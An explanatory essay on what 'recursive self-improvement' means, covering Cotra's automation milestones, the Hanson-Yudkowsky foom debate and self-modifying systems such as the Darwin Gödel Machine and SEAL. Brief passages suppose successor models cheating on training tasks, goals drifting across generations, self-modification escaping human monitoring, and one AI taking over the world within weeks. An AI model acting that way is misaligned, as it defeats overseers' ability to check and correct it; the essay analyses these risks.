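In April 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a set of milestones on her blog Planned Obsolescence by asking how much AI progress would slow down if people stopped working on it. Her question addresses the difference between RSI₃ and RSI₂ without using the word "self-improvement". She warns that a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

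Her first milestone is *adequacy*, when machines can barely keep a field going without any people. Farming hasn't reached this point, because if everyone stopped farming, the tractors would sit idle and we'd starve. The next is *parity*, when removing the AIs would slow a field down more than removing all the people would. The last is *supremacy*, when removing the people would make the field more productive. Chess has passed this point, since a human partner now makes a chess computer play worse.

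Suppose that a lab's people and AIs together make 100 units of progress a month. With invented numbers, the milestones might look like this:

| Stage | Progress with only AIs | Progress with only people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 40 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 30 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 2 |

The losses from removing people and from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Cotra guesses that farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields without machinery, but machinery produces nothing without farmers.

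This is why a large speedup is weak evidence of RSI₂. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even at face value, the figure means that the teams would lose three quarters of their output without AI, and it doesn't measure what the AI could do on its own. A lab could report a fourfold speedup while still in the first row of the table.

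An experiment that Anthropic published in April comes closer to removing people from the research. A group of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

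Those choices are the part of the job that AI does worst. Anthropic asked several models to suggest the next move at 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to go off course. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people there had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

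In April, Cotra guessed that AI research hadn't reached adequacy. If giant teams of agents replaced all the researchers, she thought, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, and said it would be hard to tell, since no company would hand over its research to AIs that could barely do it. She expected adequacy in the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. Supremacy could follow within another year, because at parity the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands.

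She applies the same three milestones to the production of AI, including chip factories and power plants, for a total of six. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate the closely related question of when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this capability is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks AI might never reach it. Their disagreement is substantive, and no definition of "self-improvement" would settle it.

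Cotra's milestones still depend on a measure of progress. Earlier in 2026, she defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow improvement on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary. Two people who chose different benchmarks could start a new verbal dispute, but they could trace it to that choice.

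### Why Lermen wants to keep the senses apart

Lermen's first reason is speed. Suppose an AI capable of RSI₁ realises that its working memory is too small for research. It enlarges its memory and uses the larger one for its next piece of research. An AI that automates ordinary research may notice the same problem, but it doesn't know which of its weights to change. Like human researchers, it has to prepare data, adjust settings, train a model and test the result. Yudkowsky concluded that RSI₁ would almost certainly lead to a fast takeoff. Lermen thinks that automated research will speed up AI development substantially, but that Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it.

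A similar gap separates RSI₃ from RSI₂. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, the whole job can't go more than ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Anthropic has already found that its engineers' reviews of new code are a bottleneck. RSI₂ would remove that limit, and Anthropic expects the pace would then depend on how much computing power was available and how efficiently AI systems used it.

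Lermen's second reason concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people would want. An AI capable of RSI₁ would probably understand how it stores its own preferences, so it might be able to preserve them while rewriting everything else. An AI that instead trains a successor faces the same alignment problem that people face now, and the goals could drift further with each generation. The successor may also be clever enough to cheat on the training tasks that its less capable predecessor designed. Anthropic also worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Pachocki describes current AI as "grown more than designed", which suggests why alignment would be hard for an AI builder too.

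The person who proposed easy and hard RSI also says that the hard kind carries no danger of misalignment, because the AI modifies itself instead of creating a successor. But that follows from a definition in which the goals stay the same, which doesn't show that a real AI could rewrite itself without changing its goals. An AI that started with bad goals would also keep them. RSI₁ has another disadvantage, noted in the reply about introspective RSI. People have fewer chances to monitor an AI when it examines and changes itself internally than when it runs experiments on another system.

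Lermen thinks RSI₁ will probably arrive eventually, perhaps because automated researchers will discover kinds of AI that are easier to understand. He therefore worries about interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. With good enough methods, an AI could adjust millions of tiny circuits in its own network one by one. One reader objected that editing models directly does little to improve their abilities today, and asked why that should change.

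If Lermen is right about the differences, mixing up the senses can mislead people in either direction. Someone who reads of "early signs" of RSI and remembers Yudkowsky's argument might expect a takeoff within days, when the evidence is that researchers are getting more done. Someone who learns that models can't understand their own weights might decide that RSI is impossible, but RSI₂ doesn't require that understanding, since people have built every current model without it.

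## Was the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate about the word "recursive"?

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a debate on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. It ran for about a month, and MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). On 5 December, Yudkowsky wrote that they seemed to have "a sticking point at the concept of 'recursion'". Two days later, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", by which he meant whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. A clearer definition of "recursion" might have ended much of the argument if Yudkowsky was right about what divided them, but it would have changed very little if Hanson was right.

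### Engelbart's mouse

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. Each improvement helps the staff make the next one, and the company keeps its best tools to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team gave the public its first look at the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and the small ones usually come from a large community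 of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect more from a small team of AIs.

"A computer mouse isn't recursive enough," Yudkowsky replied. A mouse makes some work a little easier, but it doesn't design better mice. He added that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

This answer relied on a picture of human progress as a chain. Evolution wired the human brain. People used their brains to work out methods such as science, used those methods to learn about things like gravity, and used what they learned to build bridges. They had improved every link except the first, the brain's wiring, which had stayed roughly the same. An AI could change that first link, for instance by giving itself a better memory and using it to work on the next problem. Yudkowsky reserved "recursive" for changes like this to the machinery that does the thinking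 (the self-editing sense, RSI₁).

Hanson asked Yudkowsky, "Why reserve that name only for changes to our mental architecture?" He said that many inventions let people deliberately change something they couldn't change before, and that each of these makes it easier to improve everything else.

### Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the blog, pushed this objection much further. He argued that thinking had been improving the equipment for thinking for millions of years. Our ancestors used their brains to choose mates, and their choices shaped the brains of later generations. People also think with culture and machines, which had improved enormously, and engineers were already using computers to design the next ones. Tyler thought that anyone who looked only at neurons would miss where all the change was happening.

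Yudkowsky found the claim about mates so silly that he proposed to keep it as an example, in case anyone accused him of attacking a straw man. Mate choice favours some traits over others, but it doesn't give evolution foresight. For it to resemble an AI redesigning itself, he said, Jane Cavewoman would have to fall in love with Johnny Caveman because she foresaw that a useless mutation in his visual cortex would open the way to useful ones.

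Yudkowsky also thought people made such claims because "recursive self-improvement" sounds like a good thing and applying it to humanity gives them "a nice dose of warm fuzzies". He called this an "overeager rush to apply nice labels". That may describe some people, but it doesn't fit Tyler well, because he complained that Yudkowsky himself used the term without making clear what was doing the recursing. Yudkowsky's better argument was that inventing agriculture and rewriting your own source code might turn out to have similar effects, but you can't ask whether they will until you accept that they are different things.

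Tyler accepted this. He said that intelligence had so far mostly selected among the variations that nature produced, and that in future it would design them. He also expected a dramatic change when "humans drop out of the loop" and the process could run at closer to full speed. So if we avoid the word "recursive", he and Yudkowsky agree that brains and computers had helped to shape later brains and computers, that nobody had yet redesigned a mind from the inside, and that machines eventually would. Their disagreement over whether humanity was "already" improving itself recursively was about what "recursive" means.

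Tyler's dispute with Yudkowsky was partly verbal, but they also disagreed about how the change would come. Tyler pointed out that machines already did a good deal of programming, such as translating code, tidying it and finding errors. He expected them to take over the rest gradually and saw no reason to think they would gain the ability to improve themselves all at once.

### A compiler that improves itself by 25 percent

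Yudkowsky didn't think that every program that works on itself will take off. His example was an optimising compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer and tries to make them run fast. A compiler is a program too, so a programmer can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler still does the same job, so if the programmer runs it on that code again, it produces the same output and there is no further gain.

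Yudkowsky noticed an exception. There might be so many possible speedups that the compiler always runs out of time before it has tried them all. A faster version would then get through more of them. Suppose that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and that the speedup from each pass is proportional to the amount of searching done. The second pass does 1.2 times as much searching as the first, so it finds a speedup of 1.2 × 20%, or 24%. The third does 1.24 times as much and finds 24.8%. (All of these compare the new compiler with the original, because each pass starts from the original code.)

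To see where this ends, take the original speed as 1 and write k for 0.2. A compiler with speed s produces one with speed 1 + ks, so the successive speeds are:

1, 1 + k, 1 + k + k², 1 + k + k² + k³, …

If S is the endless sum, multiplying every term by k gives kS = k + k² + k³ + …, which is S without its first term, 1. So S − kS = 1, and S = 1/(1 − k). When k is 0.2, S is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the compiler never gets more than 25% faster than the original, however many times the programmer repeats the process.

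In this example, k measures how much further improvement each improvement brings. Nuclear physicists use the same letter for the average number of fissions that each fission causes. In both cases, successive rounds shrink if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1.

| k | Speed after 10 passes | Highest speed it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 | No limit |
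| 1.2 | 32 | No limit |

When k is exactly 1, each pass adds as much speed as the one before, and the formula fails because it divides by zero. When k is above 1, each pass adds more speed than the one before.

A k above 1 doesn't guarantee that an AI will foom, because the table shows growth per pass and leaves out how long each pass takes. If k were 1.2 and each pass took five years, the system would need 50 years to become 32 times as fast. k could also change. A compiler would probably find the easiest speedups first, so k would fall over successive passes. Yudkowsky himself called it unrealistic to assume that the gains stay proportional to the effort.

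### EURISKO

The compiler gets faster at searching for speedups, but it never finds a better way to search. EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed in the 1980s, could find better ways to search. It solved problems using rules of thumb, some of which invented and revised rules, including themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played against a human.

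Yudkowsky described EURISKO as "more recursive than either humans or natural selection". Its progress still stalled, even though Lenat helped it prune its rules. EURISKO met Yudkowsky's own strict standard for recursion without causing an intelligence explosion, so knowing that a system is recursive is very little help in predicting how far it will improve.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had a substantive disagreement about why EURISKO stalled. Yudkowsky thought that it changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules, and that it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. Lenat concluded that his program had known too little, and he went on to found Cyc, a project to enter a vast stock of everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation quite plausible, but Yudkowsky thought that Lenat was wasting his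 life on Cyc.

### Bonds and chips

In his post of 5 December, Yudkowsky used a story about money to explain recursion. A man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it hears about compound interest. He buys a $10,000 bond, spends the $500 of interest every year, and announces that he is using the power of recursion. But his total earnings after t years are now $100,500t instead of $100,000t, so they still grow linearly. To get exponential growth, he would have to reinvest the interest, and then the interest on the interest. Yudkowsky had in mind a feedback loop that was both strong and sustained.

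Yudkowsky proposed testing for a recursive loop by suddenly changing the output and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. Tyler had said that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future. He guessed that computing power would then double every nineteen months with the older computers or every seventeen with the newer ones, instead of every eighteen. That would be a very weak loop, though he admitted he didn't work at Intel and might be wrong.

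He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. The first doubling takes them eighteen months. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after four and a half. The total is 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) months. This is the compiler's series again, with k = ½, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 18 × 2 = 36 months.

Yudkowsky also wrote this as an equation. If computing speed grows as eʸ, where y is the time the engineers experience, and the engineers run at that speed, then dy/dt = eʸ, where t is calendar time. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity at the finite time C. He didn't expect this to happen, because physical limits would stop it and someone would try to make the engineers smarter as well as faster.

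Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean two things. It could mean that growth accelerates, in which case it's an open question which AIs will be recursive. It could also mean a loop in which each thing that grows helps the next thing grow. Many things are recursive in this sense, but it's an open question whether their growth will accelerate. Anyone who calls an AI recursive because it has such a loop, and then infers acceleration from the word, hasn't shown that the loop makes growth accelerate.

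Yudkowsky said that he meant neither. He defined adding recursion as taking a process whose output depends on time, y = F(t), and making its growth rate depend on its output so far, dy/dt = F(y). The new process can be faster or slower than the old one. Hanson objected that under this definition nothing could be "not recursive enough", because someone has either changed the equation or left it alone. Yudkowsky explained that Engelbart had lacked a strong, sustained recursion. Hanson asked how strong it had to be, and the exchange in the book ends without a number.

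Hanson had reason to be confused, because the examples in the debate don't share a single property that could be called recursion:

| Example | Does it change how it thinks? | Do gains lead to more gains? | Does growth keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler run on itself | No, it only gets faster | A little | No |
| EURISKO | Yes | For a while | No |
| Engelbart's team | No | A little | No |
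| Engineers running on their own chips | No, they only get faster | Yes, strongly | Yes, until something limits it |

Yudkowsky used "recursive" for two different things. He called EURISKO more recursive than humans because it could change its own rules, and he called the software engineers a case of "sustained recursion" although they think the same way as before, only faster. He did say that mere speed "dodges the really difficult and interesting part of the problem".

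### The debate without the word

By the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky were both describing their disagreement without the word "recursive". Hanson suspected that they mainly disagreed about how powerful an AI's architecture (its basic design) is and how quickly people can find insights about it. Yudkowsky raised nearly the same question the next day, when he wrote that he had been asking how much of the AI problem came down to large insights and how much was "unavoidable nitty-gritty".

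Hanson doubted that there were enough deep insights to find. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, and he thought even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. He thought AI researchers kept rearranging a few old ideas, and that their systems had far too little knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture consisted mostly of deep insights.

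They also disagreed about who would benefit from an improvement. Hanson imagined many developers with customers, building to common standards and sharing much of what their AIs knew. The whole industry might then grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would be of little use to the others. He thought an AI could modify itself more easily than it could sell the modification to a rival, so the gains would stay with that AI and compound.

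The third disagreement was about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds on itself should either fizzle out or explode, since returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to produce anything in between. He also saw some evidence in human evolution that returns wouldn't diminish too sharply. Our brains are only about three times as large as those of a typical primate our size, and the later steps from early humans to modern ones didn't take longer and longer. Phil Goetz, another commenter, answered that progress on any single problem usually gets harder, as it had for chipmakers, who needed exponentially growing investment to keep Moore's law going. He could accept foom as probable, but if Yudkowsky thought it almost inevitable, he wanted to see equations with specific numbers. Hanson similarly objected that Yudkowsky's mathematics left too much out. He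 said that dozens of things speed each other up in a real economy, and the usual result has been exponential growth with a few rare jumps, while an equation with only two of them and no diminishing returns can easily go to infinity.

Hanson thought the historical record gave reason to watch for a transition, sometime in the next century, to an economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. The transition would take several years. He summarized Yudkowsky's view as being that a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to ruling the world within a few weeks, mostly by improving itself internally. Yudkowsky didn't reject this summary, but he thought that "a week" only sounded short to humans, since a single two-gigahertz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time.

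In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, quotes several passages from that debate, which address the same questions as before. Yudkowsky described a small team creating "a brain in a box in a basement" and estimated that about ten insights were still missing, perhaps only one or two of them important. Hanson said that if you gave some people better brains and isolated them in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because of our accumulated culture.

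The debate about foom was therefore substantive. The side argument about whether Engelbart or Intel was "recursive" was mostly verbal, though it also involved a factual disagreement, since Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's guess that computers had given Engelbart only a 10% advantage.

The label still mattered to both of them because it affected which evidence they could use, so their apparent quarrel over a name was a real disagreement about evidence. Hanson wrote that you can describe a new thing either as completely new or as another example of something familiar, and that the issue is which description makes the most sense. If self-improving AI belongs with farming, industry and computers, their history is a guide to what it will do. Yudkowsky thought that relying on this history would be like using the ordinary gas laws to predict what a gas will do after it has collapsed into a black hole.

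### Soares and Christiano

The argument resumed in 2022, when AI systems were learning from huge amounts of data and nobody had built a program that understood and rewrote itself. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, was tired of people asking why the institute had put so much emphasis on recursive self-improvement. He replied that the idea had been a way to answer people who thought AI could never get far beyond humans. The conclusion that mattered, he said, was that a sufficiently smart AI would leave humans "in the dust", and this could happen even if the AI changed its own code very little. He listed Hanson among the people MIRI had been arguing against, and described him as thinking that the power came from human culture and that superintelligences couldn't outstrip the rest of humanity.

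Self-improvement was also the institute's plan. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that in 2006 the institute, under its earlier name, was asking for money to build a recursively self-improving AI.

Christiano thought Soares had misdescribed Hanson as well. Christiano wrote that Hanson seemed to agree strongly that recursive self-improvement would happen, but "has a set of empirical views for which that name sounds silly", and expected it to be slower and less local than Yudkowsky did. The 2008 posts support Christiano. In them, Hanson doubted that one project would outstrip all the others, and said that growth might become hundreds of times faster.

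Christiano's disagreement with MIRI was about k. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to think that the crucial event would be k passing 1. In what he called the "boring" picture, k passes 1 well before takeoff, and nothing special happens when it does. AI starts by making human researchers slightly more productive, then helps more and more, and people can forecast takeoff from how fast AI is already improving. Another participant in the discussion added that even very weak systems can have a k above 1, and that the interesting question is how long each improvement takes.

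Soares answered that self-improvement wasn't crucial to his view. He expected AI to cross some threshold, as humans did and chimpanzees didn't, after which its abilities would increase sharply. The ability to improve itself might be one such threshold, but another could easily come first. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had caused this confusion by "conflating RSI thresholds with other critical thresholds" in the past, and he apologized.

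That is an unusually clear case of someone discovering that one term had been used for two ideas. Soares and Christiano still disagreed afterwards about whether any such thresholds exist. When someone asked for evidence of them beyond the comparison with chimpanzees, one participant replied that an AI able to do one science as well as a human would almost certainly have what it needed to do the others. Christiano expected AI to improve at research at about the same time as at other work, and to be slightly faster than people before it was radically faster.

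### Whose predictions have held up?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* was written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. It reviews the predictions in the book that people could already check and puts Hanson slightly ahead.

The best evidence for Hanson is how much computing power AI has needed. In 2008, Yudkowsky suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, and he consistently treated better algorithms as more important than bigger machines. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that most people credit with starting the current era of AI, appeared in 2012. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, it mattered most because its creators wrote it to run on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger, and most of the progress since then has depended on using still more computing power. This doesn't refute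 Yudkowsky's claim about what is possible, since someone may yet find a way to run such a mind on a desktop, but his view would have been a poor basis for predicting the following decade.

Hanson was also right that AI designs would become more alike. Most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. These systems also learn from huge amounts of human writing, which is at least close to what he meant by accumulated content.

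Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which never became a promising route to general AI. Hanson thought it slightly more likely than not that people would copy human brains into computers before they wrote an AI themselves. AI has since advanced a great deal, but brain copying looked as distant when the review appeared as it had in 2008. Yudkowsky also points to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and within days surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. He took this as proof that an AI with the right design can discard human knowledge and do better. Hanson thought it was weak evidence, because he had always expected that specialised tools could improve quickly without much content. Later systems give each side some support. The program that mastered the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and language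 models need human writing, but language models are also far more general than most people in 2008 would have expected from such a simple design.

One of the review's readers thought that Yudkowsky had clearly been right about the early arrival of powerful AI and the generality of its designs, and that Hanson had clearly been right about the importance of computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell their products to the world. This assessment seems mostly accurate.

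Two readers objected to the score for sharing. The review gave this point to Hanson because developers reuse parts of trained networks and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. One reader replied that it currently seems almost impossible for two language models to exchange what they have learned. The other thought that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. The review and the first reader could both be correct, since the review mainly covered people sharing methods and components, while the reader meant models sharing knowledge. Hanson and Yudkowsky had made predictions about both, so a fair assessment would have to score them separately.

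None of these results directly tests foom, which was supposed to come later. The speedups that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 are more relevant. AI was already helping to improve AI at two rival companies at once, while people still chose the priorities. Christiano's boring picture predicts this more clearly than the brain in a basement does, and it also fits Hanson's view that the gains would be spread across an industry. But steady progress so far doesn't rule out the possibility that Soares's threshold could still lie ahead.

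## What does it mean for an AI to write or rewrite "its own code"?

Yudkowsky reserved "recursive" for an AI that changes the machinery of its own thinking, and people often describe such an AI as one that rewrites its own code. That description is clear enough if an AI is one big program. But a current AI system has several parts, and "its own code" could mean any of these:

| What changes | Effect on the model's ability | When the effect shows |
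|---|---|---|
| The program that runs the network | Usually none, but answers may come faster or cost less | At once |
| The weights | Can change anything the model knows or can do | After seconds of training for a small adjustment, or months for a new large model |
| The training code and data | None on the current model, but the next one may be better | After the next training run |
| The scaffold | The same model can finish tasks that it couldn't before | On the next task |
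| The company's other software | None directly, though staff may waste less time | Gradually, if at all |

The rows overlap a little. A model that runs twice as fast can do twice as much reasoning before a deadline, so a change to the program that runs it may raise its scores without changing its weights. Redesigning the network usually requires training new weights, because the old ones no longer fit.

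Anthropic gives examples from different rows. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting that caused the crashes, which would normally take two or three days. In April 2026, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. Claude was repairing code at the company that makes it, but these repairs did not make Claude more capable. The crash fix brought the next model forward by a couple of days at most.

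### The program that early writers imagined

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI with goals would try to understand and improve its own workings, because a better version of itself would be better at reaching those goals. In a November 2007 talk, he said a self-improving system would have models of its own program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it reasons with. It could write new code for itself, watch that code run and "change every aspect of itself". Yudkowsky's seed AI was also supposed to understand and modify itself.

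The idea of an AI rewriting its own code makes sense for a program that people wrote line by line. Some part of its source code would do the planning, so if the AI planned badly, it could find that part and rewrite it.

A neural network has very little source code, and that code contains almost nothing the network has learned. Programmers have written working programs for running a language model in under a thousand lines. Those lines make the computer multiply and add long lists of numbers in a fixed order, and they would be the same whether or not the model knew any French. What the model knows of French is stored in its weights, and even a small model such as Qwen2.5-7B has about seven billion of them. Reading one weight per second would take about 220 years, and the reader would learn very little, because what each weight does depends on the others. Researchers have had some success in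 locating and changing the weights that store a particular fact, but nobody can pick out the part of a network that plans. A language model with full access to its source code could therefore learn little from it about how it thinks, much as a person learns little about their own mind from a textbook on how neurons fire.

### Is code easier to edit than a brain?

The researcher Max Daniel worried that people sometimes drew conclusions about advanced AI from what ordinary programs are like. He had in mind the argument that advanced AI will be much easier to improve than people are, because modifying code is much easier than brain surgery. He wasn't sure anyone had made this argument, but he thought it might be implicit in some appeals to self-improvement.

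Daniel's objection starts from the idea that code is easy to edit because people have built programming languages, which let a programmer sort a list without thinking about magnetism. Physically, rearranging the matter on a hard disk isn't obviously simpler than rearranging the matter in a brain. Daniel suspected that people could build those languages only because the programs were so simple compared with their own minds. An AI trying to edit something as complex as itself might have no such advantage.

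The table above shows the same gap in the argument. The premise that code is easier to edit than a brain applies to code that people write, such as a scaffold, but not to a model's weights, which contain most of what makes it capable.

One reader suggested comparing AI, ordinary code and brains on several separate properties instead, such as size, how easy they are to understand and how easy they are to copy. The reader expected AI to be more like code than like a brain, partly because people know its design and training objective. Daniel answered that such knowledge may not help much with the finished product. We know a lot about child development and education, for example, but not how to make a specific change to an adult's brain. He agreed that copying matters, because it lets people try many small changes on many copies at once. Another reader pointed out that even if nobody could see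 inside an AI, people could still adjust the training settings and try again, without waiting 20 years for the result. Daniel called this a fair point, and thought the argument then depended on how quickly people could see the results of a change, which could still be slow for skills that need practice in the real world.

Daniel was right that the original inference fails, but the replies give a better argument for a similar conclusion. AI may be easier to improve than people because someone can copy it, change it and test it quickly, even if nobody can read it.

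### What self-modifying systems modify

Two systems from 2025 show both kinds of change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that "writes and modifies its own code". The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

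It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a simple scaffold that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and edits its scaffold to add it. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it in an archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has dropped. The system can pick any agent in the archive to produce the next one, but it is more likely to pick one with a high score.

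After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench, a test made of real bugs from open-source projects, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found better ways to view and edit files, and had begun making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

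The weights stayed the same throughout. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the scaffold that had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% in the original scaffold. The improvement was in the scaffold and could transfer to another model. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits, but OpenAI's o3-mini was the model tested, so the edits raised the scores of a different model from the one that made them.

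The process was still partly recursive. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the edits instead of its improved descendants, and progress soon tapered off, which suggests that better agents also made better edits. But the agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents from the archive, and the researchers left rewriting training code to future work.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL, a system that changes a model's weights. The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it, much like study notes. An ordinary training procedure adjusts the weights using those notes, and the updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers also train the model to write more notes like the ones that worked best. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers. Adding the model's notes raised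 the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of training in writing notes raised it to 47%.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on eight visual puzzles. Practice raised the share of successful attempts from 20% to 72.5%. A method designed by people reached 100%, but the researchers had picked the puzzles because that method could solve them.

SEAL's model never sees its weights, because they would be far too long to feed in as text. It writes the notes, and a fixed procedure uses them to update the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a "self-edit" could in principle be any code that changes the weights or the scaffold, whereas SEAL chooses only training data and settings. Whether the model wrote the notes itself also mattered surprisingly little. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, brought the score to 46.3%. As SEAL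 learned from one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

Both results fit the argument that came out of Daniel's exchange. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits code that it can read, while SEAL can't read what it changes, so it makes copies, trains each one and keeps what works. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 would take two to three hours if they ran one after another. The same method would be much slower if each trial required training a large model from scratch.

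Some systems go further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If one person says that these systems rewrite their own code and another objects that they only rewrite their scaffolds, the two may still agree about what the systems do.

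### "AI writes 80% of our code"

When a company says that AI writes most of its code, it usually means its whole codebase. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 (more than 80%, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025) counts training code together with other code, such as web page fixes, and none of this code is Claude's weights. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude has written 80% of itself.

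The word "writes" is also open to question. One programmer compared the claim to saying that a compiler had produced 80% of a program's low-level instructions. Compilers have done that for decades without putting programmers out of work. But a compiler needs a complete program to translate, while Anthropic reports that Claude can take a vaguely described problem and work out a method.

A large share doesn't show how much human work AI has replaced, either, because code per engineer had also grown about eightfold since 2024. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand and now merges 800. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 160 would still be more than the engineer used to write. The real number of handwritten lines is lower, because the remainder includes lines that other software generated and some of Claude's that Anthropic failed to attribute. Daring Fireball's *Claim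 Chowder* (2026) suggests that something similar may be happening everywhere, with people writing about as much code as a year earlier and AI adding perhaps ten times as much. AI's share would then be ten elevenths, or 91%, even if it had taken over none of the programming people used to do.

In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's report "to some degree" a bait and switch, complaining that Anthropic warned of losing control of AI but had shown only faster coding, with people in charge throughout. Part of this dispute is verbal. When Marcus says that "recursive self-improvement" has been achieved, he means AI that is a useful coding tool (RSI₃), while Anthropic means AI that builds its successor alone (RSI₂). Both agree that Claude writes code quickly and that people choose the goals.

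Marcus and Anthropic disagree about whether more of the same will lead to AI that doesn't need those people. Marcus thinks that AGI will require new ideas as well as better code. Anthropic replies that big ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude does this kind of work well. It accepts that good research judgment might require a new idea, but doesn't think progress is likely to stall there.

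Marcus also credits the recent gains more to "harnesses and symbolic tools" than to larger networks. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) The Darwin Gödel Machine partly supports this, because the newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the original scaffold, and both improved by 30 points or more in the evolved one. But the original scaffold was deliberately basic, and a neural network wrote the better one.

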